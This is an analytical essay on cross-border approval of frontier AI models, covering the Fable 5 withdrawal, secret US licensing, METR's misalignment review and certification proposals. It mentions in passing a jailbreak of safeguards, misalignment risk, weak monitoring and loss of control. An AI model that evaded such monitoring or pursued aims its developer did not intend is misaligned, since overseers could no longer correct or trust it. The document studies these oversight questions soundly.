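The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

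Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique exposing a few minor, previously known software flaws, and it found that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, fables and hard truths about AI governance* reports that some people offered a competing explanation, blaming Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

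Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government was already in a legal dispute with the company over military uses of its models. Without a published technical finding, foreign regulators had no good way to judge who was right. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, by contrast, other authorities already knew about the two crashes and could examine much of the same evidence.

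The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on its power to require export licences by letter. Such letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Export controls fit a model's weights fairly well, because weights are a file that someone could send abroad. But most customers never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, and American export law has not traditionally treated such remote use as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to some remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law was enough.

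Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, so no judge ruled on these questions in a case brought by the developer. Negotiating may have been the quickest way to get the models back, but it also left the government free to use the same method again.

### What the home state can do to everyone else

The withdrawal affected people who had no part in the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the American government, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly harmed its business. On June 26, more than 100 vetted American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but foreign customers had to wait longer.

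Allied governments could do little except ask for access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this gave Britain no say in the withdrawal. The European Commission said that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, describing Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The Next Web (2026) reported that the EU then discussed access with the White House because Anthropic could not restore it alone.

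In 1979, European aviation authorities let DC-10s fly again before the FAA did. They could do this because their airlines already had the aircraft. A European regulator could not have done the same for Fable 5, even if it considered the model safe, because European users didn't have a copy of it.

An importing country can therefore refuse a model that its developer's home state has approved, but it can't keep using one that the home state has withdrawn. Mutual recognition agreements usually cover the first situation. For frontier AI, they would also need to cover the second, for example by requiring the home state to consult its partners and publish a technical reason before ending their access. The American government would probably want an exception for emergencies, which might cover most of the important cases.

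The home state can cut off only models whose weights stay with the developer. RUSI expects the withdrawal to encourage other countries to rely more on open models, including Chinese ones. That would protect them from a sudden American order, but open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

Other countries may also try to build their own frontier models. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier AI critical infrastructure. The EU had recently announced measures on technological independence, and a group of companies was planning a "fully sovereign" British model. RUSI doubts that such projects can make a country fully independent.

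The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' responses as mixed, although more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. The United States also had a commercial reason to end the ban quickly, because customers might not build their businesses on American models that could suddenly become unavailable. The order was repealed after eighteen days. It shows that the home state can impose such a ban, but one case is not enough to tell how often it will do so.

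An international developer could face the same problem. If several states built a model together on computers in one of them, the host could use its export laws to cut off the others. An order barring foreign nationals would also lock many of the developer's engineers out of their own model. The founders would have to agree in advance whether the host could restrict access in these ways. ITER's members accepted French nuclear law, but ITER doesn't give them anything they use every day that France could take away.

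### A licensing system without published rules

The government also intervened before a release. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but that day it gave access only to a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the government had cleared the model for a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though the June order disclaims it. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best models has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. Conner made a similar case in the legal publication Lawfare in October.

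The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, and the two articles share an author, so neither independently confirms the other. But OpenAI itself disclosed the request, so the main facts don't depend on Conner's politics. HSF Kramer's lawyers also question how voluntary the system is. The best counterargument is that no law requires a developer to submit a model, and that the government cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks. A regulator with formal licensing powers could have taken much longer.

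The larger problem for other countries is secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

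If American developers need permission to show an unreleased model to the British institute, Washington will decide whether joint tests like those of 2024 can continue. Secrecy also makes the American review almost useless as evidence abroad. EASA can rely on the FAA's work because it knows which rules the FAA applied and can ask for the reasoning. A foreign AI regulator told only that the American government has cleared a model doesn't know what officials tested or what result they required.

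A classified test may be justified when its details would help attackers, but the government could still publish the subjects it covers and the general standard for passing, and share the details with trusted partners. After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models and proposed developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared scale would let governments debate a jailbreak's severity in more precise terms than "narrow" or "grave".

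### What an outside reviewer gets to see

Independent organisations as well as governments examine frontier models. METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. For a March review, METR (2026) used an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material that Anthropic chose to share. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version.

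METR followed the same procedure for a review, published in May, of the risk that models could automate AI research. It reviewed an original and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to make corresponding changes to the public report. An outside reviewer with no legal powers can therefore improve a developer's safety case, at least when the developer wants the review to succeed.

The next report, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, was much larger. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR published its review of the misalignment part in October.

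METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But METR based this more on the limits of the models' abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It considered Anthropic's report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and was not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The conclusion is therefore hard to apply to the next model, because greater abilities would remove the main reason for thinking the risk was low.

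The review also drew on examples that Anthropic showed METR but left out of the public report. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator that read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and couldn't have discovered this by reading more carefully.

METR could also see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. The FAA had far stronger legal powers over Boeing and still lost track of how MCAS had changed, so a right to see documents doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice the important ones. But an importing authority without that right would depend on the developer's goodwill. To rely on a review like METR's, it would need to know what the reviewer asked for and what the developer refused to provide.

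### What governments and companies promised in Paris

On November 9, 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety in Paris. The meeting produced a declaration, which appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

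The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. If they do this, regulators will find it easier to compare other countries' tests with their own. Companies also promised to support evaluation by qualified independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse.

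Developers also agreed to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The declaration doesn't specify when a developer must shut down a model or who could order a shutdown.

The commitments on incidents are less definite. Governments and companies recognised the value of classifying incidents the same way and promptly sharing information about serious cyberattacks, failures to control AI, and early signs of serious harm, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only source of warning when a developer keeps quiet.

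*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. It sets no shared limits on risk and no penalties, and no signatory agreed to accept another's approval of a model. National authorities still set the standards, so the declaration resembles the Convention on Nuclear Safety more than an aviation agreement, but it lacks the convention's legal force and regular peer review.

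The American government's absence also makes the commitments signed by American companies less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI can promise to share test results and warnings, but the government could restrict what they tell foreigners, as it restricted who could use Fable 5.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two countries with the most capable developers have been holding their own talks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not specify them. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from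 the talks included this.

The announced subjects are incidents, unspecified guardrails and human control, but not joint tests or recognition of each other's reviews. Prompt incident warnings are still a sensible start for rivals, because each side can benefit from them without trusting the other's regulator. Governments also began with early notification after Chernobyl.

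## Proposals for dividing AI approval between international and national bodies

Shared approval requires more trust between governments than exchanging incident warnings does. Outside the EU, governments have not agreed to rely on one another's approval of AI models. Academics, campaigners and the heads of AI companies wrote most of the proposals for doing so.

### Certifying countries instead of models

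In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave individual models to national regulators. They modelled it on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The plan excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence use.

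To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the international standards into its own law and show that its regulator could enforce them. The assessors would probably judge results as well as rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it scores countries on eleven outcomes. Judging results matters because ICAO's audits show that countries with good laws don't always enforce them well.

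In one version of the plan, each country would license three things:

- frontier models trained with more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations, a common measure of the computing power used in training
- the firms that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

A developer would describe a planned model to its national regulator before building it, and either the developer or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would then control access to the finished model. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed firms and report customers training frontier models.

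Certified countries, rather than the organisation itself, would impose the penalties. They would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips and models to them. A country that lost its certificate would presumably face the same restrictions as one that had never joined. Its developers would lose foreign customers and perhaps their supply of chips, which would give them a strong reason to press their government to fix the problem.

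Trade sanctions often fail because each country would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from an uncertified partner would put its own certificate at risk. Each member would then have its own reason to enforce the rules, and members would have to act together to avoid doing so. But governments would find this stricter agreement harder to launch, and if one large market left, others could abandon the stricter terms.

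The proposal cites a study of treaties which found that agreements with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. But the aviation precedent is weaker than the proposal suggests. In practice, the FAA lets airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO's standards keep their existing American routes, although Trager and colleagues describe it as able to bar them. Governments would probably be even more reluctant to cut off a country whose AI models their own businesses used every day. If the United States lost its certificate, for example, the other members would have to give up most of the leading models or abandon the rule.

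An import ban would also be hard to enforce because customs officers can't tell from a finished product whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country. The proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

Secrecy is the main reason for leaving examinations to national regulators. International inspectors who examined the most advanced developers could learn how to build similar models, and some governments might join the organisation for that purpose. National examination reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because writing a good standard can also require secret knowledge. For instance, to set a sensible limit on computing power, the organisation would need to know how efficient the latest training methods were.

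Trager and colleagues reply that some useful standards, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, need little secret knowledge. For others, the organisation could treat secret knowledge as the IAEA treats national intelligence, showing it only to a few staff who have signed confidentiality agreements. They concede that countries with frontier developers would still sometimes refuse to share what they knew.

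Countries without the money or expertise to supervise developers could ask the organisation to do it, while still imposing penalties themselves. This could suit an international developer based in a small country. The host country could call in international examiners, provided the founders had agreed to put the developer under the host's law.

Countries would also come into conflict over who controls the organisation, because powerful countries' interests differ more over AI than over aviation. The organisation could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. This would make the leading AI countries more likely to join, but it would also let them help decide whether their own regulators passed.

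### One developer for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes replacing competing frontier developers with a single international one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Member states would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which EU law classes a model as posing systemic risk.

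They argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because its abilities might grow rapidly during training, so someone must watch the training and be able to stop it. A single developer would also have no competitor pushing it to take risks. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger models only after showing that the earlier ones were safe.

National regulators would still have substantial work to do. The ban could use two limits on the size of training runs. Governments would prohibit training above the higher limit, and national regulators would monitor and audit projects between the two. Governments would also order cloud companies to refuse training runs that are too large, check that other members were doing the same, and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. Companies could keep developing specialised AI,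 such as systems that read medical scans.

The plan gives much less detail on approval of the consortium's own models. Someone would have to verify that its results were safe before it released them to members, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who. In a companion proposal, *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) expect innovation to go ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe and beneficial, so the leaders would be judging their own project. The consortium proposal does allow for a separate auditor like the IAEA. That would be better if the auditor had its own staff and could stop a release.

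It is also unclear whether a member could refuse a model that the consortium had released, although the plan explains how members would share the benefits. A government might reasonably want to keep a powerful model out of its hospitals or power stations until its own regulator had tested it.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several other problems. A single centre might produce fewer new ideas, so they would accept a network of up to about ten laboratories. Better training methods could make a fixed limit on computing power useless, so members would have to keep lowering it. Admitting many countries would make secrets harder to protect, so most members would join the ban but not the most advanced research.

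They do not address whether governments would agree to this, but suggest that the United States and a few partners could start with national bans. That was more plausible in 2023, when a handful of American companies led the field. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. A ban without China would now leave strong competitors free to continue.

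The proposal's main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for those chemicals, but AI companies would have to stop their most valuable work without a replacement to sell, and might have to wait years for the consortium to produce one.

### National licences and shared audits

Other proposals would keep several developers and give national regulators more power over them. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the government institutes that test AI models into independent regulators. Each would issue the separate licences needed to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, operate a large data centre, or build an application on a licensed model.

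The application licence resembles the aviation rules on design changes. Applications that did not make the model significantly more capable would get automatic approval, and the rest would get a review. Misclassification would be a risk here too, since a company that gave a model new tools might honestly underestimate what the combination could do.

The regulator could withdraw licences, order shutdowns, delete AI systems and seek criminal penalties. It would also enforce a list of prohibited abilities, which includes improving or developing other AI systems. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI already wrote most of the code at major AI companies, so a broad reading of that ban would prohibit the way they work now. A regulator would have to define it much more narrowly or expect the companies to fight it.

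If every country followed ControlAI's plan, a developer could need a separate examination in each of them, as reactor companies do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed linking national institutes by treaty. The treaty would set a computing-power threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper calls the treaty "conditional" because development could continue as long as the audits went well.

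The institutes would probably need to recognise one another's results. The most revealing tests require access to a model's internal workings, and a government may give that access only to its own security-cleared staff. The institute in the developer's country would therefore do much of what a certificating authority does in aviation. A pause would also depend heavily on that country's government, which would have the most direct power to enforce it.

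Countries could find it difficult to agree on when the treaty should apply. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The limit would also need regular changes, perhaps every few months, as training methods improved. If every member had to ratify each change, the treaty would soon be out of date, so members would have to let a committee change the limit.

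The tests are a bigger weakness. Britain's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, and no one can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues reply that regulators could combine test results with evidence about a developer's security and management in a safety case, much as nuclear regulators do. Decisions would then depend less on any one test, but countries would have to agree on how to weigh different kinds of evidence.

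Proposals also differ on whether tests should have to show that a model is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would convince policymakers of a real danger, such as a trial of whether non-experts can do more with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to show that the model is safe, though they accept that nobody can yet do this fully.

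If one country allows a release unless a test reveals danger and another requires positive evidence of safety, the same test report could justify approval in the first and refusal in the second. This would complicate mutual recognition of approvals.

### Adapting the FAA's process to AI

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the most direct adaptation of aircraft certification. A regulator would supervise any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

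| Stage | What happens | Closest step in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Training authorisation | The developer describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects, and the regulator verifies the safety and security measures | None; a nuclear construction licence is closer |
| Monitored training | The regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one | Agreeing the certification basis and the means of compliance |
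| Compliance | The regulator checks the results of the experiments against the list | The manufacturer shows compliance and the FAA makes its findings |
| Deployment | The regulator issues a card stating the conditions of use, with instructions for continued safety | The type certificate and maintenance instructions |
| After deployment | The developer keeps up the required safety and security measures | Reporting of failures and correction of unsafe conditions |

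The certification basis (the list of requirements a model must meet) would be set later than it is for aircraft, because an AI regulator would write much of the list during training, as it learned what the model could do. This makes sense for a product whose abilities are hard to predict, but a developer could spend a large sum on a model before knowing all the requirements.

*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's safety record as a reason to copy its process. American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 to the time of the report, with more than ten million flights a year. But this figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes abroad and, like other national accident rates, can't show how much certification contributed to safety.

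Salvador identifies five obstacles to using the process for AI. A developer might use a model internally without permission. The regulator might not be able to write a complete list of requirements, or find reliable experiments to test each one. Computing power might be a poor guide to which models need review, and the process might slow American innovation. Writing the requirements and finding experiments to test them are probably the hardest, because aviation regulators built up their rules over decades of accidents and AI regulators have no comparable experience. Salvador proposes starting now on better tests, clearer conditions for release and ways to track computing power, so that they are ready before a government adopts the scheme.

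In June 2026 Amodei proposed a simpler version, in which models above a computing limit would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or private organisations under government inspection would do the testing. The government could then block or reverse a release.

The government could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such limits could have affected the withdrawal of Fable 5 that month, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in them. They would also help foreign regulators, who could give more weight to a decision based on a published test of a named risk.

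Amodei's plan would leave authorisation to national governments. Democracies would form a coalition with compatible standards, and their regulators would learn from one another, but each country would retain full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Access to chips is a stronger incentive than ICAO can offer, but the arrangement ties safety standards to a geopolitical contest. A country outside the coalition might see a refusal on safety grounds as another way of holding it back.

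In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast developers could use AI to build better AI, and let the government block risky training. Part of the approval decision would therefore come before the model exists, as in *Certified Safe*. Amodei also supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Those aims may conflict, since China could demand easier access to chips in return for cooperating.

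### An American standards body paid for by industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by American brokerage firms and supervises them under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

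The body would define frontier models by their results on a set of benchmarks rather than by computing power. It would write the tests and update them perhaps every three months. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body would also work with developers on serious flaws found after release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Hassabis does not say who could withdraw a model that had already passed.

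Quarterly updates would be far quicker than the IAEA's procedure for changing a safety standard. But thirty days is a short time for an examination, and a foreign regulator that had to wait for the American results would have even less. To decide before the model's release, other countries would need to receive the model or the evidence at the same time as the United States.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, and the White House was already reviewing a similar plan that Bessent had helped develop, according to Claims Journal. But Trump had not yet seen that plan, and officials had not said how they would fund the regulator or what it would test. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed that there should be outside testing before release and that the United States should set the terms for a body with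 international reach.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that allied governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide international standards. Its experts also liken this funding to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing debt paid for the ratings. Public representatives outnumber industry ones on FINRA's board, but the experts note concerns that their interests can shift over time.

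Hassabis favors industry funding because the body would need first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts, and it would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. The Council on Foreign Relations experts suggest a compromise: AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay for deciding what counts as safe. This would protect the standards better than a rule about board seats. The evaluators would also need secure funding, because a body that depended on a developer's fees might hesitate to fail that developer's model.

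Control by the White House could be just as damaging. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026. The president would therefore control an office with the power to block models, which Senator John Thune wanted. He would also control a FINRA-style body that reported to the Treasury, which Gadinis says was the administration's plan by September. Trump had just said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

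Gadinis would instead copy the board that writes international accounting standards. Accountants' organisations started its predecessor in 1973. In 2001 they separated the board from the industry that funded it, and its members gave up their ties to firms. A group of securities regulators later gained a veto over who could join the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, although the United States uses its own.

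A similar board for AI could write standards that no single government controlled, and auditors could check whether developers followed them. But the board could not stop a release. A government would have to make the standards binding and act when an auditor found a failure, so this plan protects the writing of standards from control by a single government better than it protects the decision to authorise a model. American regulators might also keep their own standards, as they did in accounting.

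The other obvious gap in Hassabis's proposal is China. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that it is unclear why China would follow an American standards body. Hassabis's framework could apply to a frontier model from any country, so a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have a reason to take the tests. That incentive would not affect models used only in China, and would do little about models whose weights anyone could download. Hassabis hopes the American body would be a starting point for shared international standards, but Chinese officials would probably want to help write them.

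### The September call and the case for a network

The call that the President of the Republic of Finland published on September 21, 2026 is a more international starting point. Under its proposals, companies would accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models reach certain levels of ability.

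States could therefore meet because a new model had passed a test of, say, its ability to design weapons. But the statement gives the institution no power to approve or withdraw a model. It also leaves open whether "verification" means examining models, as a safety regulator would, or checking compliance with an agreed limit, as nuclear safeguards inspectors do.

The leaders and ministers on the original list came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

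The absence of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would matter least for writing standards. The signatories could agree on tests and require them for models sold in their own markets, and the EU's market alone is large enough to interest most developers. Verification would be much harder because the most important models and data centres are in the two absent countries. The institution might have to rely on whatever developers and their governments chose to show it.

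The signatories left the statement open for other leaders to endorse. Trager and colleagues had earlier argued for starting with a smaller group because it can make a wider agreement easier by giving members an alternative if talks with everyone else fail. They had hoped governments could agree on the structure of a new organisation within six months of a summit, but three years later the September signatories were asking governments only to explore one.

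Komaitis supports the call for testing but doubts the need for a single global institution. Komaitis thinks governments already depend too much on AI companies for technical evidence, and wants more countries to build their own expertise. The precedent Komaitis cites is the internet, where separate organisations handle technical standards, addresses and security. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, response teams formed in many countries, and a forum formed in 1990 to connect them without a central authority taking over.

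This objection applies most strongly to examining models. The joint tests in different languages already gave countries a reason to do some of this work themselves, and Komaitis adds that local evaluators may notice problems in public services that a distant team would miss. A network would also be harder for one government or company to control, and one institute's error would be less likely to mislead everyone.

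The internet comparison is weaker for authorising and withdrawing models. Response teams can usually protect their own networks, but an evaluation institute can't examine a model if the developer refuses access, or make a foreign developer correct one. Komaitis accepts that AI is much more concentrated than the internet and asks for secure access to models, common standards, and accreditation of institutes. A body that set those standards and accredited institutes would closely resemble the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed, so the proposals for a network and an overseer are closer than they seem.

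### Templates for mutual recognition

Accreditation would show a regulator that a foreign institute was competent, but not how to use the institute's report. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a set of UN documents that could help. One would provide templates for agreements in which countries recognise one another's AI rules or assessments. It would also set a minimum standard for documenting how developers classify risks and what they disclose, and list which national rules are equivalent.

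A second document would contain a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared categories of risk. A UN scientific panel and national regulators would develop it together. Countries would keep their own laws, and existing organisations would continue to write technical standards. The UN would bring all the parties together, which Camelli and de Mooij consider important because 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance.

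Templates could save small countries from negotiating each agreement from scratch, but they would not create the confidence between countries that an agreement needs to work. The FAA and EASA can use a detailed agreement because each inspects samples of the other's approvals and may suspend acceptance. A useful AI template would therefore need blanks where each country lists the subjects it trusts its partner to examine and the evidence for that trust.

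The UN process is also poorly suited to negotiation. Governments designed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a two-day annual discussion that does not draft binding treaties, and gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij hope to work around this by using two years of consultations to prepare a text for the General Assembly. That would be fast for the UN, but several generations of models could appear in that time.

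### Who would do each job

| Proposal | Writes the standard | Examines the model | Authorises use | Monitors use | Withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | International organisation, with national regulators | Developer or third party, under a national regulator | National regulator | National regulator, or the organisation on request | National regulator; the organisation can only decertify the country |
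| AGI consortium | Consortium and its members | Consortium | Not clearly assigned | National regulators, for smaller models | Consortium can stop its own training |
| National licensing institutes | National regulator | National regulator, using the developer's safety case | National regulator | National regulator | National regulator |
| Conditional treaty | Treaty, for the computing limit | National institutes, sharing results | Institutes, by letting development continue | Institutes | Institutes can pause development |
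| Stage-by-stage certification | National regulator, partly for each model | Developer, with checks by the regulator | National regulator | Developer, under the deployment card | National regulator, presumably |
| FAA-style testing law | National government | Public agency or authorised private testers | Government can block release | Developers report incidents | Government can reverse release |
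| Industry-funded standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies | A pass becomes a condition of entering the US market | The body and developers deal with flaws | Not assigned |
| September call | International institution and governments | Independent evaluators | Not assigned | Governments share incident reports | Not assigned |
| UN recognition templates | Existing standards organisations, with a UN minimum for paperwork | National regulators, using a shared framework | National governments | National governments | National governments |

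These plans would treat an international developer differently. Under jurisdictional certification, its access to foreign markets would depend on the regulator of the country where it trained its models. Under the American standards body, it would eventually have to pass the same tests as any other company seeking American customers, wherever it was based. Only the consortium plan assumes a developer that belongs to many states, and it is the vaguest about who outside the developer would examine the model.

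## Which parts of the two models work for AI, tested on an example

Many of these proposals borrow a procedure from aviation or nuclear power that depends on features of that industry. Aircraft certification works partly because the design stays fixed, engineers can calculate how safe it is, the review can take years, and a country that refuses an aircraft can keep it out. AI models lack most of these features, so anyone copying a procedure should first check whether the features it depends on hold for AI.

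### Safety targets

Aircraft engineers work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The limit applies to each way the aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA's guidance on safety assessment, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), allows less severe failures to happen more often.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate allowed, per flight hour |
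|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The catastrophic figure dates from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. It therefore limited all system failures together to one per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so the authority assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

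Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts instead. If two parts each have a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and meeting the numerical target isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

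Reactor targets are looser and apply to the whole plant. The American goal is no more than one core damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For a large early release of radioactive material, the usual target is one per 100,000 years. If 400 reactors worldwide only just met these targets, the world could expect core damage every 25 years and a large early release every 250. The NRC says safety goals are for general guidance, not specific licensing decisions. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, reports that recent accident studies found significant margins between these targets and the health goals behind them.

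Both industries therefore use the numbers to support engineering judgement. An AI regulator would find such numbers much harder to produce, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates to multiply together.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose measuring a system's failure rate without examining its internals. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable rate and the range of inputs it covers, such as pictures of pedestrians with a certain amount of glare. A tester then takes a random sample of inputs that the system handles correctly and varies each one slightly, many times. For each variation, the tester records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did during the test. The tester then averages these estimates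 across the sampled inputs and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the rate the regulator set.

The method would suit shared approval in some ways. Two countries could use the same measurements but set different limits. The tester doesn't need the model's weights, can work out the sample size in advance, and can repeat the test after a significant update.

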